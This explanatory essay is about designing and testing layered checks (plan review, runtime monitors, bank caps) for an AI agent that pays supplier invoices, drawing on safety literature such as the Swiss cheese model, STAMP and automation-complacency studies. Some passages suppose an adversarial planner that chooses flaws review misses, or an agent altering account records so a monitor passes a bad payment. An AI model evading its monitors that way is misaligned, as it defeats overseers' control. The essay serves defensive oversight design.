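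The earlier example with easy and hard flaws shows how large the effect could be. When 10% of flaws were hard, 4.2% of all flaws got past both checks. If every flaw is hard, review misses 60% and the monitor misses 70% of those, so 42% get past both. Each check is still as good at detecting each kind of flaw, so r(i) and m(i) in the covariance formula are unchanged, but the shares p(i) have moved towards the kinds that both checks tend to miss.

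The objection is sound against any claim that rests on past miss rates, including those of model-based judges. The best reply is that some runtime checks do not rest on miss rates. In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, the chance that both systems fail is at most C + PA × PB. If the planner always finds a flaw that review misses, PA is 1 and the bound becomes C + PB. With the earlier values of 1 in 100,000 for C and 1 in 100 for PB, the bound rises from 0.002% to about 1%. That is 500 times worse, but it holds however the planner chooses its flaws, because a perfect check has no weakness to find. For example, no plan, however clever, can exceed a cap at the bank if the cap works correctly.

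The reply covers only the harm the check rules out, and it holds only if the planner cannot influence the check or the facts it uses. That again requires separate credentials and records. For other harms, the company can test its checks on flaws designed to be hard to catch and repeat the test whenever the planner changes, but this will provide less certainty than a limit the agent cannot alter.

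### Measuring independence with planted flaws

A company can estimate the conditional miss rate directly. It plants known flaws in realistic plans and sends the plans through its usual review, without telling the reviewers which plans contain flaws. It then runs the plans that still have undetected flaws in a test environment with the monitor on, and counts how many of those flaws the monitor also misses.

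Even if the monitor catches all of them, its miss rate may not be zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of no misses among n unrelated flaws is (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 300 and q = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. So if the monitor misses none of 300 flaws, we can be 95% confident that its conditional miss rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3/n.

The expensive part is finding flaws that review misses. If review misses 7% of planted flaws, the company needs some 4,300 to end up with 300:

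| Flaws missed by review, all caught by the monitor | Upper limit on the conditional miss rate (95% confidence) | Flaws to plant if review misses 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 430 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 860 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 4,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 43,000 |

Better review means the test needs more planted flaws. If review misses only 1% of flaws, the company has to plant 30,000 for 300 to get through.

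Running the monitor on the flaws that review caught is also useful. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the monitor misses 62% of the flaws that review missed but only 8% of those that review caught. The two rates would be about the same if the misses were independent, and a gap this large reveals the dependence even in a fairly small test.

The planted flaws should be varied, because three hundred versions of one mistake, such as swapped digits in an account number, provide little more evidence than one. They should also resemble real flaws, which is easier if the company draws on past incidents. Flaws written by a language model may be of kinds that such models already detect. The test will reveal a shared server or password only if it includes outages and stolen credentials.

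Some evidence suggests that measured dependence carries over to new cases of the same type. Li and Hai measured the models' error rates and correlations on half of their items and used them to predict how groups of models would perform on the other half. The predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the results, compared with 84% when they assumed independent errors. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the result doesn't answer the objection about a planner whose flaws change in response to the checks.

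Chemical plants and refineries instead assess independence by examining the design. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, described the method in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). Engineers count a safeguard as an independent protection layer only if it meets three criteria. It must be effective, meaning able to prevent the harm by itself. It must be independent of whatever started the problem and of every other layer they count, so two alarms that depend on one sensor normally count as one layer. It must also be auditable, so that someone can test it and document the result.

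To qualify, a layer typically has to fail no more than one time in ten when it is needed. For a runtime monitor, that means a conditional miss rate of at most 10%, which a test on 30 flaws with no misses would support. The design criteria and the planted-flaw test find different problems. An engineer can see a shared sensor on a diagram, but a diagram would not have shown that two of Knight and Leveson's student programs failed on the same inputs.

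Here is how three runtime checks in the supplier job would fare against a payment to the wrong account:

| Runtime check | Effective by itself? | Independent of plan review? | Auditable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewing model judges each payment again | Sometimes | No, it is the same model and reads the same records | Partly, since its miss rate may change with each new version |
| The bank caps the total at $420,000 | No, the cap doesn't affect who receives the money | Yes, if neither the agent nor the reviewer can change it | Yes |
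| The bank holds each payment until the supplier confirms the account by phone | Yes, unless a fraudster controls the phone number | Yes, if the number was on file before the job began | Yes, staff can test it with a false account number |

Only the phone confirmation would count as a safeguard against this hazard. The cap would count as a safeguard against a different one, a run that pays out more than the reviewers approved.

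## The Swiss cheese model and its critics

In the Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defence, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, made the model famous. Critics object that the model encourages people to treat defences as independent, and that some accidents happen even when every part works as designed.

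### How the model began

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to three people. Reason became interested in everyday errors in the early 1970s, and by the late 1980s he was studying disasters such as Chernobyl. He contributed the idea of latent conditions, which are weaknesses that a decision leaves in a system, sometimes years before they matter. He contrasted them with active failures, the errors and rule violations of people who work directly with the system. In 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a pub napkin, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air accident investigator, suggested the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s.

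In the early version of the model, only the last of the five planes was a defence. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes the others as senior decision makers, line managers, working conditions and the work itself. A bad decision at the top could weaken every plane after it, so the planes already depended on one another. Reason cited an analysis of 180 reports of nuclear plant incidents, which identified 387 root causes. People were responsible for at least 92% of these, but the plants' operators were responsible for only about 8%. Most came from maintenance or decisions by managers.

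The Swiss cheese image appeared in *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. This became the best-known version of the model, although its diagram leaves out most of the earlier detail. It shows slices, holes and an arrow, but doesn't distinguish latent conditions from active failures.

### Random holes and lasting holes

Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, gives the popular reading, in which holes open and close at random and harm occurs when they line up. If each of four slices had a hole 10% of the time, independently of the others, a hazard would get through all four once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴).

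Reason's wording partly supports this reading, because he wrote that the holes keep shifting and line up only momentarily. But he also wrote that latent conditions create long-lasting holes, such as alarms nobody trusts and procedures nobody can follow. One decision can open holes in several slices. If a budget cut disabled all four defences 1% of the time, about 1 in 100 hazards would get through, a hundred times as many as the simple multiplication suggests.

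Even people who use the model disagree about what it shows. Perneger gave health professionals the diagram without labels. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, most recognised a slice as a barrier and a hole as a failure, but only half read the arrow as the path to an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

### Dominoes, triggers and causes

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on 27 student programs with John Knight, is one of the model's harshest critics. In *Safety III* (2020), she calls it a redrawn version of the domino theory, which Herbert Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich's five dominoes were a worker's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident and the injury. In her view, both models explain accidents as chains of failures, each leading directly to the next, and put too much emphasis on human error.

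The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins replies in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) that the domino and Swiss cheese models use opposite ideas of cause. In a row of dominoes, the first one's fall is sufficient to bring down the rest. In the Swiss cheese model, each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Suppose a fraudster changes a supplier's account number before Monday. The money is lost only if the reviewer and the runtime guard both miss the change, and neither miss has to cause the other.

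Hopkins is right about this difference, and in 1990 Reason had already described each factor as necessary but not sufficient. Reason also traced operators' errors back to the organisation. But *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) still groups the two models together as "chain-of-event models".

The reply does not answer Leveson's criticism that the model is linear, by which she means that causes run in only one direction, so that A affects B but B never affects A. Plan review and a runtime monitor can affect each other. The reviewer determines which flaws reach the monitor, and the monitor's good record may change how carefully the reviewer reads the next plan. The cheese diagram does not represent this second effect. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason published a version with feedback arrows in 1995 but soon abandoned it.

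Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, objects more broadly to the model's view of cause. In *Safety Differently* (2015), he argues that the model takes from Newton the idea that a large effect needs an equally large cause, whereas small, ordinary compromises can lead to disasters. Hopkins answers that Newton's third law is about forces; a light pull on a trigger can kill someone without breaking any law of physics.

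Dekker also doubts the value of analysing past accidents, because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators don't need to predict the future, only to find something that would have prevented the accident if it had been different. At Knight Capital, for example, a check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have caught the fault. Investigators could establish that without predicting when another broker would make a similar mistake.

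An earlier objection by Dekker, from 2006, matters more for anyone designing checks. People who picture a system as a set of separate parts may improve each part and neglect the whole. A company does this when it tests its reviewers and its monitor separately and never counts how many of the reviewers' misses the monitor catches.

Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model because it covers the whole system, including senior managers as well as frontline workers. They also value it as a simple picture that people from different professions can discuss. Reason himself conceded that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. That is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, but it also means nobody can use the model to work out how much protection a second check gives.

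Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that some of the criticism is commercially motivated, since consultants sell rival methods. Reason and Wreathall also ran a consultancy, so the suggestion doesn't favour either side.

### Bhopal and the question of independence

Leveson argues that the model assumes independent slices, which real systems almost never have. Her main example is the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people in 1984. The chemical reacts violently with water, and the plant had many defences against a leak:

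- a refrigeration unit kept the chemical cool, and an alarm warned of high temperatures;
- spare tanks could take the contents of a tank in trouble;
- a scrubber could neutralise escaping gas;
- a flare tower could burn gas that got past the scrubber;
- a water curtain could knock down whatever remained.

Demand for the chemical had fallen, and the company cut costs by halving the operating and maintenance staff and switching off the refrigeration. The scrubber and the flare tower were out of operation for lack of maintenance. Several defences were also badly designed. An audit two years earlier had listed the plant's deficiencies, but the company never corrected them. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate devices would have made the disaster look practically impossible.

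Hopkins agrees that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he doesn't blame the model for this. In his view, major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, and asking why they were missing leads investigators to examine the organisation. Bhopal fits that description well. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the picture misleads people. It does if they multiply the slices' failure rates without first checking what the slices have in common.

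### When every part works

Leveson's other main objection concerns accidents in which no part fails, such as the Airbus A320 that overran a runway in Warsaw in 1993. After landing, an A320 slows down partly by reversing its engines' thrust and raising panels on its wings. Doing either in flight would be dangerous, so the software first checked that the aircraft was on the ground, using signs such as weight on the wheels on both sides. The pilots landed in rain and wind with the right wheels first, and the left wheels touched down nine seconds later. The software held back the reverse thrust and the wing panels during those seconds, and two people died when the aircraft ran off the runway. Leveson points out that the crew and the software had both done what their instructions required.

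The software's check was the kind of guard used for agents, and it worked as specified. More reliable code would have produced the same result.

Hopkins does not answer this objection in his essay. A defender of the model could call the guard's definition of "on the ground" a latent condition, because Reason lists design deficiencies among the causes of lasting holes. That label describes the accident fairly well afterwards, but it doesn't show a designer how to find the problem before the aircraft flies, since testing each part against its requirements would reveal no hole.

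### STAMP: safety as control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as a control problem, using "control" as in a thermostat controlling a heater. Designers start with the losses they want to avoid and work out which constraints would prevent them. They then ask who or what enforces each constraint.

A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback about it and relies on a picture of its current state. If that picture is wrong, a controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still cause harm. In Warsaw, the software treated the aircraft as not yet landed. Controllers can also control other controllers. In the supplier job, the monitor controls the agent's payments, the finance manager decides the monitor's rules, and the company's directors decide how much time the manager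 has to set those rules.

A related method for finding hazards, STPA, examines each action a controller can take. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Here they are for a monitor that can put a payment on hold:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | The monitor lets a payment go to an account number that changed after Monday's review | It compares the payment with the new database, where the agent has already altered the number |
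| The controller acts when it shouldn't | The monitor holds a correct payment, and the supplier stops deliveries | The supplier has a new name that isn't on the approved list |
| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor places the hold after the bank has sent the money | It reads the bank's records only once an hour |
| The controller stops acting too soon or continues too long | The hold expires overnight, and the money goes out before anyone has phoned the supplier | A programmer made holds expire after 12 hours so that forgotten ones wouldn't delay payments |

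The first row is a miss and the second is a false alarm. The last two rows are easy to overlook in a test that counts only misses and false alarms, because in both the monitor detects the bad payment but the money still goes to the wrong place. The company can turn each row into a requirement. For the last row, it could require that a hold end only after a member of staff records what the supplier said on the phone.

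STAMP gives no failure rates, so it cannot replace a test with planted flaws. It also misses any loss that nobody thought to list.

### 140 correct payments and no wages

Suppose the company has $450,000 in the bank on Wednesday. It owes its staff $180,000 in wages on Friday, and its next large payment from customers arrives the following Monday. Many of the 140 supplier invoices aren't due for weeks, but the agent pays all of them on Wednesday afternoon.

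Every payment satisfies its rules. Each invoice is confirmed and open, each amount and account number is correct, no payment exceeds $5,000, and the total is the approved $420,000. But the payments leave only $30,000 in the bank, so the company cannot pay its staff on Friday.

Plan review did not catch this either. The reviewers compared the steps with the invoices and found no errors. Before the company used an agent, an accountant paid the invoices and always waited until the wages had gone out. Nobody had written that constraint down, and it was lost when the agent took over the work.

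An analysis that starts from losses has a better chance of finding this constraint, because being unable to pay the staff is an obvious loss to put on the list. The constraint itself is simple. Before each payment of v dollars, a guard can test

balance − v ≥ 180,000.

The invoices average $3,000, so the guard would let through about 90 payments, worth $270,000, and hold the other 50 until the customers' money arrived. A daily cap of $50,000 would also have left enough for the wages, but only by luck, because it was meant to limit fraud.

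One could describe the missing guard as a missing slice of cheese, but nobody would have found it by looking for holes in the company's existing slices.

### How defences hide one another's decay

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that defences in depth are likely to degenerate systematically when the pressure to cut costs dominates. His reason was that breaking one of several defences usually has no visible effect, because the others still work. People under pressure to save time or money therefore get no warning when they go too far.

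Suppose the finance manager in the supplier job phones every supplier to confirm its account number. This takes two days, so the manager stops phoning about small invoices and later stops altogether. Nothing goes wrong, because the monitor blocks the occasional bad payment. Meanwhile, the engineer who looks after the monitor switches off a rule that causes many false alarms, believing that the manager still confirms the accounts by phone. Each decision would be sensible if the other defence were still in place, but together they mean that a payment to a forged account can go through.

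Rasmussen found this pattern in the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident includes extra equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, a berth that didn't suit the ship, and pressure on the crew to save time. People in different departments and companies made these decisions separately, and none of them could easily see how little safety margin remained. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final error would probably only have postponed the accident until something else set it off.

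This objection applies more to diagrams with fixed slices than to Reason's own account. He had warned in 1990 that elaborate defences in depth make a system opaque to the people who control it.

A wider safety margin may not help, because people adapt to it. Drivers with better brakes, for example, may drive faster. Rasmussen preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise working near them. He also wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The company could apply both ideas by having the monitor send the finance manager every flaw it catches that review missed. If the number rose from two a month to ten, the manager would know before any money was lost that the reviews were getting worse.

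### When more protection adds risk

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to respond. Safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. In 1966, metal plates came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked coolant, and some fuel melted. Designers had added the plates late in the project as a safety measure. The monitor that blanked the pilots' displays on Flight 903 is a similar case.

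Scott Sagan of Stanford University applied this concern to security guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he gave three reasons why more guards might produce less security:

- **Common-mode error.** One new guard might be working for the attackers and help them defeat the others. If each guard had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such an insider, a force of 20 would have a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 100 would have a 9.5% chance.
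- **Social shirking.** Each guard may make less effort because others are also on duty.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer may take greater risks elsewhere.

Runtime checks can add risk in three ways. Each new monitor that can release payments needs access to the bank, which gives an attacker another account to steal. A reviewer may leave difficult questions to the monitor, and managers may let the agent make larger payments because two checks are in place.

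These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that an added check usually does harm. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Such a simulation can show that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs in real facilities. The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn agreed that extra guards can cause problems and added that they can weaken the guards' sense of belonging to a team. But he points out in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's arguments only show the need to think carefully about the number of guards. More guards might still make a plant substantially safer.

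The harm also depends on the kind of check. A spending cap at the bank adds very little complexity and doesn't need the power to release money, while a monitor that can edit records or restart the agent adds far more ways for things to go wrong.

### Whether a second check makes reviewers careless

Experiments on automation complacency show that people watch a reliable machine less carefully than they should. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers perform flight tasks by hand while also catching any engine faults that an automatic monitoring system missed. The volunteers caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it alternated between good and poor. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both cases, so the problem came partly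 from having other work to do.

*Lean Back or Lean In?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports a newer experiment that compared people who inspected circuit boards alone with people who inspected them after a robot. Of the defects that the robot missed, those who followed it found 3.3 on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups searched nearly all of each board and reported similar effort. Time spent on a review may therefore be a poor sign of how attentive the reviewer was.

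Records of permission requests suggest that people who supervise AI agents also approve most things out of habit. In 2026, Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and later that they approved 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not careless in itself, but testers who received planted dangerous commands approved most of those too.

People become less likely to review each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it runs instead of approving actions in advance, which can be sensible for work that is easy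 to undo. This suits payments less well, because the user may interrupt only after the money has been sent.

None of these studies tested the situation that matters most here, a reviewer who knows that a monitor will check the work afterwards. The earlier example with 9,000 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones shows how much carelessness it would take to cancel the monitor's benefit. The monitor misses 5% of the easy flaws and 70% of the hard ones:

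| Plan review | Easy flaws that review misses | Hard flaws that review misses | Flaws that get past review | Flaws that get past every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, without a monitor | 1% | 60% | 690 | 690 |
| Careful, with the monitor | 1% | 60% | 690 | about 425 |
| Less careful, with the monitor | 10% | 80% | 1,700 | 605 |
| Careless about hard flaws, with the monitor | 10% | 95% | 1,850 | 710 |

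In the third row, review misses more than twice as many flaws as before, yet review and the monitor together still do better than careful review alone. In the last row they do slightly worse. Careless review misses 810 more easy flaws, but the monitor catches all but about 40 of those. Carelessness about hard flaws does much more harm, because the monitor misses most of those too. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on what the monitor handles badly, such as whether a request for new bank details is genuine, and leave sums and duplicate payments to the code.

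A company can measure the effect on its own staff by telling half its reviewers that a monitor will check the plan later and the other half that theirs is the only check, then comparing how many planted flaws each group misses. With about 300 unrelated flaws in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 7% to 14%.

Planted flaws may also keep reviewers alert, for the same reason that the volunteers in the flight experiment watched an unreliable system more closely. Airports already plant images of fake weapons in the X-rays that security staff examine, and the staff find out at once whether they missed one.
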